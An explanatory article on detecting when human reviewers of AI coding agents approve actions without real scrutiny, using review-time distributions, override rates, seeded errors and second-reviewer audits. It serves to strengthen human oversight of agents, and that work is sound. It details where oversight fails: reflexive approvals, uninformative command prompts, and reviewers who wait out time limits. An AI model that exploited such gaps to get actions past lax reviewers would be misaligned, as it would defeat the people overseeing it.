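# Detecting Rubber-Stamping by Human Reviewers of AI Agents from Review Logs

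## What rubber-stamping is and what a review log records

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop: the model proposes a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and notes that it may include approval checkpoints, which govern how much the agent does on its own. At such a checkpoint, or approval gate, the agent shows a person the action it proposes and waits for an answer before anything happens. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a typical approval gate. By default, it asked the user before running a command or modifying a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started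 with an automated check instead of these prompts, though users can switch back to approving actions themselves, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

An approval step like this protects people only if the reviewer would sometimes refuse, and for a reason. Reviewers who approve dozens of actions a day may stop examining them, a failure called rubber-stamping. It is hard to see from outside because approving by reflex leaves nearly the same record as approving after careful reading.

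### One row of the log

That record is the review log, which has one row for each action the agent proposed. The two rows below are invented and show one reviewer, R7, about three months apart.

| Action | Size | Time shown | Time decided | Decision | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to the billing module | 42 lines | 3 March, 10:14:05 | 10:15:47 | Approved | R7 |
| Edit to the billing module | 40 lines | 9 June, 15:31:20 | 15:31:26 | Approved | R7 |

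R7 took 102 seconds in March and six seconds in June. What these times measure depends on when the clock starts. If it starts when the agent asks for a review, they measure review latency, which includes any time the request spent in a queue. If it starts when the action appears in front of the reviewer, they are closer to active review time, the time a person spends examining the action before deciding, but they still include interruptions such as phone calls. The size column is a proxy for complexity. The reviewer column matters because a team average can hide one veteran who has stopped reading when several newcomers still read carefully.

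The decision column can hold more than yes or no. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a company's draft standard for recording work that people and agents share, distinguishes approval, rejection, abstention, escalation to someone else, and approval of a version the reviewer has edited. For an edit, the record keeps the agent's version, the exact change, the reviewer, the reason and the time. CHAP uses "override" only for such edits, but for analyzing logs it is more useful to count any decision other than approving the action unchanged as an override.

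Logs in practice often record less than this. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists one field for whether the answer was accept or reject and another for the source of the decision, such as a preset rule or the user. Fiddler, a vendor of monitoring software, describes a trace entry that records the user's answer to a prompt and how long Claude Code waited for it. By default, Claude Code leaves commands and tool inputs out of the exported log, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring* page, so an analyst has little basis for judging how complex an action was.

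The field for the source of the decision is important because many approvals involve no reviewer. The user has told the program to stop asking. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either run the program with its permission checks bypassed or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In the small user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people reported using "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. An analyst who counts the resulting rows as reviews will mistake these automatic approvals for the decisions of a reviewer who instantly approves everything.

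### The definition, and four things that look the same

Rubber-stamping is approving actions without an examination that could have led to a different decision. An approval counts as rubber-stamping if nothing the reviewer did would have revealed a problem had there been one, even if the action was actually fine. Because most actions a competent agent proposes are harmless, rubber-stamping causes no visible problems until the agent proposes a harmful one.

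R7's six seconds in June fit this definition. They fit several innocent explanations as well.

The agent may have improved, and if its mistakes have fallen from one edit in ten to one in fifty, a reviewer who has noticed has good reason to override less often and look less hard. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had to distinguish this from habituation in *Habituation at the Gate*, which followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's record to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation because, they argue, reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as deeply as before.

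That inference is weaker than it sounds. Reviewers who rightly expect fewer mistakes have reason to inspect less, and better code leaves less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop in effort may be rational. They also acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved, and the agents received updates during the period.

The reviewer may have improved instead. After three months, R7 knows the billing module and where this agent tends to go wrong, and may find in six seconds what once took a minute and a half. Yu and colleagues found that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had already done and hardly at all with the calendar date. This is some evidence against a general improvement in the agents as the explanation, but it doesn't show whether reviewers became more efficient or stopped checking.

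The actions may also have become easier to review. Forty lines that rename a variable need less reading than forty lines that change a tax calculation, but the log records the same size for both. Yu and colleagues found that the median size of submissions stayed flat, which rules out shorter submissions as an explanation but not simpler ones. The mix of actions can also shift when a team changes its settings, for example by adding a sandbox, a sealed environment in which an agent may act without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut the number of Claude Code permission prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts are a different set, probably a harder one, so a reviewer's figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

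The last possibility is that R7 checks lightly on purpose, because a mistake would do little harm. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about how they answer agents' requests. Of those who answered the permission questions, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and several interviewees relaxed when a sandbox confined the agent. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but even as a deliberate policy it is rubber-stamping unless the reviewer glances at each prompt to confirm that it is low-stakes, and would have stopped at a deletion.

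### Two awkward cases

A careful reviewer can read every word of every prompt, spend two minutes on each, and still not know what the commands do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that most approval prompts in production systems consist of a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper assigns 31 of the 290 reports it analyses to uninformative approval, meaning that the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files.

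The diligent reader is rubber-stamping under this definition, because nothing in the command would have changed the answer. They read the command but did not examine it. A reviewer with partial understanding can examine an action for one kind of mistake and rubber-stamp it with respect to another in the same two minutes. For example, someone who cannot follow a script but would balk at the word "delete" examines the script for that danger but not for others.

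A reviewer may approve an agent's edit in four seconds because an automated test has already run on it and passed. If the reviewer looks at the result and would have rejected the edit had it failed, the examination is real, although a machine did most of it. Four seconds are enough to read a test result. The approval is sound for whatever the test covers, but the reviewer hasn't checked anything else, and a test that shows an edit works doesn't usually show whether anyone wanted it. People tend to forget this limit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct once it had passed its unit tests.

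Anyone who ranked these two people by review time would get the order wrong.

### Why reviewers disengage

Research on automation gives two reasons to expect reviewers' scrutiny to fade. The first is automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a machine they are monitoring because it is nearly always right. The second is habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps repeating. Reviewing a competent agent's actions all day encourages both, because the agent is rarely wrong and the approval prompts are so similar.

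In a literature review that reports no new experiment, Mitchell and colleagues trace the worry to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. In 1983 she described an "irony of automation" in which operators lose skill and understanding of the situation as a system does more by itself, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in.

Coding agents provide some direct evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the program submits for approval. Users are evidently willing to disagree when they are given something readable to review, although plans may also simply give them more to object to. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt partway through showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about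 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

That steep fall is what we would expect from habituation, but it should be interpreted with care. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points rather than tracking how any one person changed. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also published the result in support of its own product, an automated check that replaces most prompts.

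In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers think this figure is too low because it relies on self-report. A fifth said they approve by default, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully.

### What a log can be asked

Mitchell and colleagues propose treating the quality of oversight as something an organisation can measure, and they name three kinds of sign, which they call "signatures". Time-based signatures are reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays constant, and review times that don't increase as the agent's operations become more complex. Override signatures track whether the reviewer rejects the agent's proposals less often over time or as the work becomes more complex. Evidence-seeking signatures, which they put forward as a new idea, track whether the reviewer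 asks for more information when the stakes rise, since they reason that "a reviewer who stops asking questions has likely stopped reviewing".

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and does not test any of this. For the first two signatures, it cites earlier studies of AI-assisted decisions under time pressure and of alert fatigue in clinics, settings quite different from approving shell commands. It warns that the monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. It also suggests that a decline in disagreement would point to growing acquiescence rather than a better agent, but the data of Yu and colleagues show that the decline alone is not enough to distinguish the two. A log like R7's has no column for the evidence-seeking signature, so someone would have to start recording which files the reviewer opened and what the reviewer asked the agent.

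Every signature of rubber-stamping has the same central difficulty, which is that a review log records decisions and times but not the reviewer's attention or whether the agent was right. Two hundred approvals in a row could be 200 good actions, or 190 good actions and ten misses, and the log would look the same. The quantity that matters is the detection probability, the chance that a reviewer overrides a wrong action. Calculating it requires a list of the wrong actions, which a team doesn't normally have because finding them is the reviewer's job. A team can create such a list by planting seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among the real actions.

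An ordinary log can be used to compare a reviewer's current behaviour with their past behaviour. Review time is the most direct measure, and a fall in it shows that R7 now decides faster. The override rate is the share of reviewed actions that R7 does not approve unchanged. The complexity slope is the coefficient that measures how much R7's review time rises with the complexity of the action, and it drops towards zero when R7 spends no more time on hard actions than on easy ones. All three measures need a baseline, which is a model of the reviewer's normal behaviour, to show whether a six-second review time in June is temporary or part of a lasting change.

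## What the distribution of review times shows

R7's six seconds of review in June could have been recorded as six minutes of review latency if the request had first waited for R7 to leave a meeting. Latency can also rise while scrutiny falls. Yu and colleagues found that latency rose along with the approval rate in their GitHub data, and they attributed the rise in latency to longer queues rather than slower reading. To study how closely someone examines actions, an analyst needs active review time, which can't be calculated from only two timestamps per action.

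### What the log must record

The software has to record when the reviewer switches to or away from the review window. Counting only the time spent in that window excludes most interruptions. It also excludes the time a reviewer spends in an editor looking at the surrounding code, which is often the best part of a review, so the log should include time in linked tools where possible.

A review window can have focus when nobody is at the desk. To tell whether someone is there, the log also needs to record scrolling, clicks and key presses, and the timing needs an idle cut-off, which stops the clock after a set time without any of them. But someone puzzling over a difficult function may sit still for three minutes, and a 30-second cut-off would discard most of that time. It is safer to store the raw events and apply the cut-off during analysis, so the analyst can check whether the results change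 between a one-minute and a five-minute cut-off.

Scroll records can also show that a reviewer skipped part of an edit. If a 100-line edit fills three screens and the reviewer approved it without scrolling past the first, they did not read the rest, however long they took.

Logs need to mark batch approvals. A reviewer who looks at a list of 20 actions for 200 seconds and clicks "approve all" may leave 20 rows of 200 seconds each, which add up to more than an hour of apparent reviewing. Dividing by 20 gives an average of ten seconds per action, but the reviewer may have spent all 200 seconds on one of them. Logs can also understate review time. If someone reads five related edits first and then approves them one after another, four of the approvals take about two seconds each and look automatic. To avoid understating the time, the log has to record which action was on the screen at each moment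 as well as which one the reviewer was deciding.

### Why review times belong on a log scale

Review times can't fall below zero but have almost no upper limit, so most reviews of similar actions bunch together, with a long tail of slow ones. Many of the factors that slow a review also multiply the time it takes. An unfamiliar module, for example, might double the time for both a short edit and a long one. Taking the logarithm of review times makes the distribution roughly symmetrical, because going from one minute to two then counts the same as going from two to four.

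If the logarithm of a time follows a normal distribution, the time itself is lognormal. *Test item response time and the response likelihood* (2009), a paper on computerised exams, gives the density of such a time *t* as

$$f(t) = \frac{1}{t\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left[-\frac{(\ln t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

where μ is the mean of the log times and σ their standard deviation. The median time is e^μ.

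Suppose R7's careful reviews of a 100-line action take a median of 117 seconds, with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.5 on the log scale. Then μ is ln 117, or 4.76. One standard deviation above the median is 1.65 times as long, or 193 seconds, and one below is the median divided by 1.65, or 71 seconds. About 95% of careful reviews take between 44 and 312 seconds. The mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), or 133 seconds, which is higher than the median because the slow reviews raise it.

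The evidence for this shape comes from exams rather than from reviews of AI agents. The psychometrician Willem van der Linden, in *A lognormal model for response times on test items*, fitted the model to an adaptive test from the US armed services. It fitted very well, while a normal distribution of the raw times could not reproduce the skew. In van der Linden's model each question has a time intensity, β, and each person has a speed, τ, so that

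$$\ln T = \beta - \tau + \varepsilon$$

where ε is random variation, whose size depends on the question. For reviews, β belongs to the action and τ to the reviewer. Someone whose τ is higher by 0.69 takes half as long over everything.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose R7 approves 30% of these actions in five seconds and reads the other 70% as carefully as before. The mean falls from 133 seconds to 94 and the median from 117 to about 88. Both figures are still consistent with a reviewer who spends about a minute and a half on each action. A reviewer who examined every action but took a quarter less time would have the same median.

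Three in ten reviews now take five seconds or less. Before, one in ten took less than 62 seconds and one in a hundred took less than 37. Under the lognormal model, a careful review would take five seconds or less about once in seven billion. That figure isn't reliable, because real data don't follow any model that far into the tail, but the current rate clearly reflects a different kind of behaviour.

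The median is a particularly poor measure for detecting rubber-stamping. If 49% of R7's reviews were five-second approvals, the median would still be about 42 seconds, but at 51% it would drop to five. The mean changes more gradually, but a single long entry can distort it. In a batch of 100 reviews, one action left open for two hours would raise R7's mean from 94 seconds to about 165, well above the original 133, even though almost a third of the reviews are now reflexive approvals.

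The geometric mean, found by averaging the log times and converting back, works better. In the same example, it falls from 117 seconds to 45. On a log scale, five seconds is as far below 117 seconds as 46 minutes is above it, so rapid approvals lower the mean a lot. But it doesn't show whether R7 has sped up a little on every review or stopped reading on some of them.

### Separating rapid approvals from careful reviews

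A mixture model addresses that question by assuming that the log contains two kinds of review, each with its own lognormal distribution. If *y* is the log of the review time, its density is

$$f(y) = \pi f_R(y) + (1-\pi) f_C(y)$$

where f_R describes rapid approvals, f_C careful reviews, and π is the share of rapid ones. Software estimates five numbers: the share, and a centre and a spread for each kind. A common method starts from a guess and calculates how likely each review is to be rapid. It then re-estimates the five numbers with those probabilities as weights, and repeats until the numbers settle.

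The probability that a particular review is a rapid approval follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{rapid}\mid y) = \frac{\pi f_R(y)}{\pi f_R(y) + (1-\pi) f_C(y)}$$

The table applies this to R7, with 30% rapid approvals centred on five seconds. It shows two possible spreads for the rapid approvals because the answer depends on the spread.

| Review time | Probability of a rapid approval, spread 0.5 | Probability of a rapid approval, spread 1.0 |
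|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 98% |
| 30 seconds | 3% | 64% |
| 40 seconds | 0.1% | 20% |
| 60 seconds | under 0.1% | 2% |

The spread hardly matters at ten or 60 seconds. At 30 seconds, a review that is almost certainly careful under the narrower spread is more likely rapid than careful under the wider one. The wider spread is plausible. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) used data from a real vocabulary test to estimate a spread of 1.5 for answers that students gave without thinking and 0.5 for considered ones.

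An analyst therefore does better to add up the probabilities than to judge individual reviews. If they sum to 60 across 200 reviews, an estimated 60 were rapid, even if nobody can say which ones. The actions also have to be comparable, so in a real log the model should use times already adjusted for complexity.

The model groups reviews only by how long they took, so a reviewer who glances at a passed automated test and approves in four seconds, like the one in the earlier example, falls into the same rapid cluster as someone who clicked by reflex. Fast rejections should be treated separately and not labeled "rapid approval", because someone who refuses a command to delete a database after three seconds has plainly examined it.

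### What exam researchers learned from rapid guessing

Rubber-stamping resembles what test researchers call rapid guessing, in which students who have nothing to gain from a test sometimes pick answers before they could have read the questions. In 2005, Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong plotted the response times for each question and found that nearly all the plots had two peaks, one of them below ten seconds. They set a threshold for each question by eye and defined response time effort as the share of questions on which a student took longer than the threshold. A student who exceeded the threshold on 36 of 40 questions would score 0.9. R7, with 30% rapid approvals, would score about 0.7 on an equivalent measure.

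*Comparing different response time threshold setting methods to detect low effort* (Soland, Kuhfeld and Rios, 2021) reviews the evidence on this measure and reports a reliability of about 0.97, meaning it is highly consistent across a test's questions. The measure also agrees with students' own reports of their effort. Most importantly, rapid guesses are right about as often as chance would predict, which is good evidence that the students weren't thinking.

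The results depend on the threshold, though, which can be set in several ways. The simplest is to use the same number of seconds for every question. Another is to use a percentage of the average time for each question, typically 10% or 30%. A third is to fit a mixture model to the response times and set the threshold at the low point between the two peaks. Researchers can also set it at the response time where accuracy rises above chance.

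Soland and colleagues compared all of these thresholds, except the fixed number of seconds, on data from a reading test that 728,923 American schoolchildren took. They used the 7,826 questions with at least 100 responses. Each question had four options, so blind guessing should be right 25% of the time. Answers faster than the 10% threshold were right at close to that rate. Answers faster than the 30% threshold, or than the mixture's threshold, were right about 45% of the time.

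That is a serious problem for the looser thresholds, because the test adapted to each child and children generally got about half of the questions right. If every flagged answer were either a blind guess or an ordinary attempt, a 45% rate of correct answers would mean that only about one in five was a blind guess. Many of the others may have been half-hearted attempts. Soland and colleagues cite a study that retested students who had shown low effort the first time. Rescoring the first test with the 10% threshold removed about a third of the distortion in their scores, and thresholds of 20% or 30% removed two-thirds or more. A looser threshold catches people who skim as well as those who don't read, but it also catches some who are simply quick.

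The mixture model had other problems with these data. Its threshold was above 100 seconds for 13.3% of the questions, so it would count a 90-second answer to one of them as a rapid guess, which few people would. For most questions, three clusters fitted better than two, and Soland and colleagues found little guidance on what a third would mean. A review log could also have three clusters, such as reflexes, skims and full readings. Setting the threshold by accuracy avoided these problems but produced no threshold for nearly a quarter of the questions. The answers this method flagged were right at about the chance rate, but Rios and Deng (2021), in *Does the choice of response time threshold procedure substantially affect inferences*, point out that this validation is circular, since the method picks its threshold to produce that result.

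Mixtures did much better in simulations by Holopainen and colleagues, who generated data under 4,680 sets of conditions and knew which answers were guesses. The mixture method came closest to the threshold that would produce the fewest errors. In the easier cases, typical guesses were about 20 times faster than considered answers, similar to the difference between five seconds and 117. When 10% of the answers were guesses, the method misclassified 1.8% of all answers. In the harder cases, where guessers glanced at the question first and were typically less than three times faster, it misclassified 6.7%.

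The method's error rate was 6.7%, and nearly all of the errors were missed guesses. Since guesses made up only 10% of the answers, the method missed about two-thirds of them. Even the best possible threshold missed more than half. Likewise, if a reviewer skims each 100-line action for 43 seconds instead of reading it for 117, review time alone will not reliably separate the skims from the careful reviews.

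These simulations also favor the mixture method because their data came from the kind of distribution it assumes. An earlier study by the same group used a real vocabulary test, and the methods misclassified 8.0% to 16.4% of answers. That study had no perfect record of who was guessing and relied instead on how fast each student could make a simple choice.

Holopainen and colleagues recommend fitting a model with one cluster and a model with two, then comparing them by a criterion that penalises extra parameters. If the two-cluster model scores better, the analyst estimates a threshold and discards it if it is higher than the median time. This routine is sensible for review logs too, but two parts of it don't apply to them.

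One check is that the rapid cluster holds no more than about 20% of the answers, as is normal in exams. If a reviewer rubber-stamps half of the actions, their rapid cluster would fail this check and the rubber-stamping would go undetected.

Accuracy is worse at revealing unexamined approvals than at revealing guesses on a test. Someone guessing on four-option questions is wrong about three times out of four, but a reviewer who approves everything from an agent that is right 97% of the time will also be right 97% of the time. To check whether rapid approvals are unexamined, a team needs to plant known errors in the agent's work. If the approvals are unexamined, they should let almost all of those errors through.

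Exam researchers also have far more data for each question. The smallest samples in the simulations had 500 answers to the same question, and the methods performed worst at that size when guesses were rare. R7 may review only 200 actions in a month, all of them different.

### Is anything under 60 seconds suspect?

Teams without a statistician may want a fixed rule, such as treating any approval in under a minute as suspect. The next table shows how that rule and three others perform on careful reviews of a 100-line action. All the cut-offs come from R7's baseline. The expert in the last column reads as carefully as R7 but twice as fast, with a median review time of 58.5 seconds.

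| Rule | Cut-off | R7's careful reviews flagged | Expert's careful reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minute | 60 seconds | 9% | 52% |
| 30% of mean time | 40 seconds | 1.6% | 22% |
| Mixture, at even odds (spread 0.5) | 23 seconds | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 10% of mean time | 13 seconds | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

The one-minute rule works acceptably when rubber-stamping is common. If 30% of R7's approvals take five seconds, about four in five of the reviews the rule flags are those rapid approvals. If only 2% take five seconds, the share falls below one in five, and a manager who acts on the flags will mostly question careful work.

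The rule is worse still for actions of other sizes. If a ten-line action typically takes 30 seconds, a careful reviewer will break the rule 92% of the time. If a 1,000-line action typically takes eight minutes, a reviewer can approve it after 61 seconds without breaking the rule. In exams, fixed thresholds have generally been only a few seconds long and have tended to flag too few people rather than too many. Rios and Deng combined 19 studies and found that thresholds set without looking at the data usually identified fewer rapid guessers than thresholds based on response times. The choice of threshold made almost no difference to a group's average score, but they warn that it can matter for individuals, and an organisation monitoring reviewers is usually interested in individuals.

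A very short fixed time limit is still useful. Hardly any careful review of 100 lines takes less than ten seconds, so a run of approvals that fast is worth checking even if nobody has fitted a model, though the limit will miss reviewers who skim but take longer than that.

A personal baseline solves the problem of the fast expert. The expert's mean is 66 seconds, so the 30% rule gives a cut-off of 20 seconds and flags 1.6% of careful reviews, the same as for R7. Growing expertise also looks different from lapsing attention, at least at first, because it shifts the whole distribution toward shorter times instead of adding a second hump. To reach five seconds by skill alone, R7 would have to become 23 times faster.

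A tab left open inflates the mean review time and can also make a reflexive approval look careful. If R7 opens an action, goes to lunch, and approves it five seconds after coming back, the log shows an hour-long review and the mixture model classes it as careful. The analyst can recover most of the true review time by using focus events and an idle cut-off. Deleting every very long review would discard these reflexive approvals along with the real investigations.

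There is no such fix for a reviewer who waits before clicking. R7 could open an action, wait two minutes without reading it and approve it, and the review time would be normal. Missing scroll events might reveal this, but it is easy to scroll without reading. Soland and colleagues mention slow guessers in exams too, students who start on a question, realise that it is too hard and then answer haphazardly. They see an advantage in response times because students don't know anyone is recording them. This advantage is lost when reviewers know about a one-minute rule, since they can satisfy it by waiting a minute.

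Even an accurate measurement of active time leaves open whether a shorter review is a worse one. In a theoretical paper, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which a mistake, if there is one, takes κ minutes to find on average. If an agent is wrong with probability *q*, a reviewer who wants to minimise total time, including the cost of mistakes that slip through, should check for

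$$V^* = \kappa\,\ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

minutes, where *c* is the cost in minutes of a missed mistake and *R* the cost of repairing one that the reviewer finds. When *q* is below q†, checking costs more than it saves and the best time is zero. Stopping then might be economical, but approving without looking would still be rubber-stamping.

With Lijo's example values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is about 0.85%. If an agent's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the best checking time drops from 12.3 minutes to 4.3, and in both cases about 0.85% of actions contain a mistake that gets through. A reviewer who wrongly believes the error rate has fallen to 2% when it is still 10% also spends 4.3 minutes per action, but lets mistakes through in 4.2% of actions. Lijo assumes that reviewers weigh costs precisely, and the paper's only experiment used AI reviewers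 rather than people. But if people behave roughly like this, a fall to 4.3 minutes could come from a reviewer who has judged the agent correctly or from one who has overestimated it and lets through five times as many mistakes.

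## What a falling override rate can and cannot show

A shorter review is not always a worse one, so it also helps to look at what reviewers decide. A reviewer who rejects or edits an action has at least found something to object to. If R7 overrode 5% of the agent's actions in March and 1% in June, the drop could mean that R7 had stopped checking them or that the agent had improved.

### What goes into the override rate

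R7 may override an action that is wrong or one that is perfectly sound. Let *q* be the agent's error rate, meaning the share of its actions that are wrong, and *d* the detection probability. Let *f* be the rate of needless overrides, which is the share of sound actions that R7 overrides anyway. Then

$$\text{override rate} = qd + (1-q)f$$

The wrong actions that R7 lets through make up *q*(1 − *d*) of all actions. An ordinary log gives the override rate but none of the three quantities on the right. The table shows one possible case for March and four for June.

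| Situation | Agent's error rate (q) | Detection probability (d) | Needless overrides (f) | Override rate | Wrong actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 10% | 50% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| June, better agent | 2% | 50% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| June, less careful reviewer | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| June, some of each | 5% | 20% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| June, less careful but fussier reviewer | 10% | 10% | 4.4% | 5% | 9% |

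The override rate falls from 5% to 1% with either the better agent or the less careful reviewer, but nine times as many wrong actions get through with the less careful reviewer. When *f* is zero, the share of all actions that are wrong and get through is *q* minus the override rate, so a team that doesn't know *q* can't calculate it.

Both changes can happen together. In the "some of each" case, R7 catches a much smaller share of mistakes than in March, but less harm results because the agent makes far fewer of them. A team might accept that for routine edits, but it should worry more if it relies on R7 to stop a rare, disastrous command.

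A steady override rate doesn't guarantee careful review either. The fussier reviewer misses nine mistakes in ten but rejects enough sound actions to keep the rate at 5%. In the extreme case, someone who rejects one action in twenty at random has an override rate of 5% whatever the agent does. A high detection probability also means little by itself, because a checker who faced no limit on false alarms or penalty for them could detect every error by rejecting everything, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out.

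Needless overrides are common wherever edits count as overrides, because reviewers rename variables and reword messages to suit their taste. Measuring them takes little time. R7 made about ten overrides in 200 reviews in March, and a colleague could sort those into justified and needless ones in an afternoon. Removing the needless ones leaves *qd*, which the team can split into *q* and *d* only with information from outside the log.

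### Telling a better agent from a worse reviewer

The most direct way to tell whether the agent has improved or R7 has lapsed is to have someone else re-examine a random sample of the actions R7 approved. About 1% of them will be wrong if the agent has improved, and about 9% if R7 has lapsed. In a sample of 100, an auditor who catches every mistake would expect to find one in the first case and nine in the second. If the team treats five or more as a sign of a lapse, it will wrongly suspect R7 about 0.4% of the time and wrongly clear R7 about 4.5% of the time. If the auditor catches only half the mistakes, the team needs a larger sample and must allow for the ones the auditor misses.

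Teams can also count the bugs, reversals and incidents that they later trace to approved actions. In March, 5% of all actions were wrong but approved. That share falls to 1% if the agent has improved and rises to 9% if R7 has lapsed, so the direction of the change distinguishes the two cases even if the team discovers only a third of the mistakes. Some defects take months to surface, and the comparison fails if the team starts looking harder for them halfway through.

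Comparing R7 with other reviewers takes less work. If a team randomly assigns the same agent's actions to several people, an improvement in the agent should lower everyone's rate of justified overrides by about the same proportion. A fall in R7's rate alone therefore suggests that R7's reviewing has changed. If everyone's rate falls, the agent may have improved or the whole team may have stopped reading.

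Having a second person review the same actions separately allows a direct estimate of a reviewer's detection probability. Suppose R7 and a colleague each examine 1,000 actions, R7 finds ten mistakes, and the colleague finds 50, including five of R7's ten. R7 caught five of the colleague's 50, which suggests a detection probability of 10%. If the colleague had found only ten, again including five of R7's, the estimate would be 50%. R7's log would contain ten overrides in either case.

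This estimate assumes that the two reviewers miss mistakes independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, explains why that is usually false. Some mistakes are hard for everyone to spot, so people tend to miss the same ones. In a classic experiment it cites, 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. If R7 and the colleague both catch the obvious mistakes and both miss the subtle ones, the estimate of how much R7 catches will be too high.

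Seeded errors avoid this problem, since the estimate no longer depends on a second reviewer.

Ghanem proposes comparing a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. If the reviewer never rejects sound actions (*f* is zero), dividing the override rate by the error rate gives the detection probability, *d*. An override rate of 1% then means the reviewer catches 50% of mistakes if the agent is wrong 2% of the time, and 10% if it is wrong 10% of the time. Needless overrides can make this estimate far too high. If the agent errs 2% of the time, a reviewer who catches no mistakes but rejects 1% of sound actions has an override rate of 0.98%, and the same calculation gives a detection probability of 49%.

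### What zero overrides can show

Ghanem also argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". That is right over a long enough period, but it is unfair to careful people over a short one, when the machine may not have made any errors.

If a reviewer overrides each action with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of no overrides in *n* reviews is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a true rate of 5%, the chance of none in 60 reviews is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Setting (1 − *r*)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for *r* gives an upper 95% bound of about 3/*n*, the highest override rate still reasonably consistent with seeing none. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such research, recommends it for samples of more than 30.

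| Reviews with no override | Upper 95% bound on the override rate | Chance of this if the true rate is 5% | Chance of this if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 36% | 82% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 4.6% | 55% |
| 200 | 1.5% | under 0.1% | 13% |
| 300 | 1.0% | under 0.1% | 4.9% |

Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time, and R7 catches half of its mistakes and makes no needless overrides. R7's true override rate is then 1%, and a run of 60 reviews is more likely than not to contain no overrides. A run with no overrides becomes surprising only at about 300 reviews.

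The bound applies to the override rate, so what it implies about detection depends on how often the agent is wrong. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, no overrides in 60 reviews means that R7 probably catches less than half of the agent's mistakes. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the same result puts no limit on *d*, because even a perfect reviewer would override only 2% of actions.

A long streak of approvals is also weaker evidence of rubber-stamping when someone has searched for it. Among 20 careful reviewers who each override 5% of actions, there is about a 61% chance that at least one has no overrides in their latest 60 reviews. Yu and colleagues recommend "streak audits", in which a second person inspects the work of anyone with a long run of approvals. These audits are a reasonable way to choose what to check, but a careful reviewer with a 5% override rate will produce a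 streak of 60 after about 410 reviews on average, which is two months' work for R7. Real streaks will be even more common, because an agent's mistakes tend to cluster around a bad update or an unfamiliar task, with quiet stretches between. A CUSUM chart for overrides is better suited to repeated checking, because its designer accounts for false alarms when setting the threshold.

### How approval changed among 400 GitHub reviewers

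Real reviewers' override rates fall with experience, judging by Yu and colleagues' *Habituation at the Gate*, which follows people on the code-hosting site GitHub over about seven months of 2025. Each review was of a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. Some figures below compare the earlier and later halves of each person's record, and others compare the first and last tenths.

| Measure | Early | Late | Periods compared |
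|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 30.1% | 36.8% | Halves |
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% | Tenths |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | Tenths |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | Tenths |
| Median review latency | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Halves |

The paper also gives change-request rates of 11.2% for the earlier half and 5.6% for the later half, but these look like a mistake. Averaging its own figures for each tenth gives about 8.9% and 6.7%, a much smaller fall.

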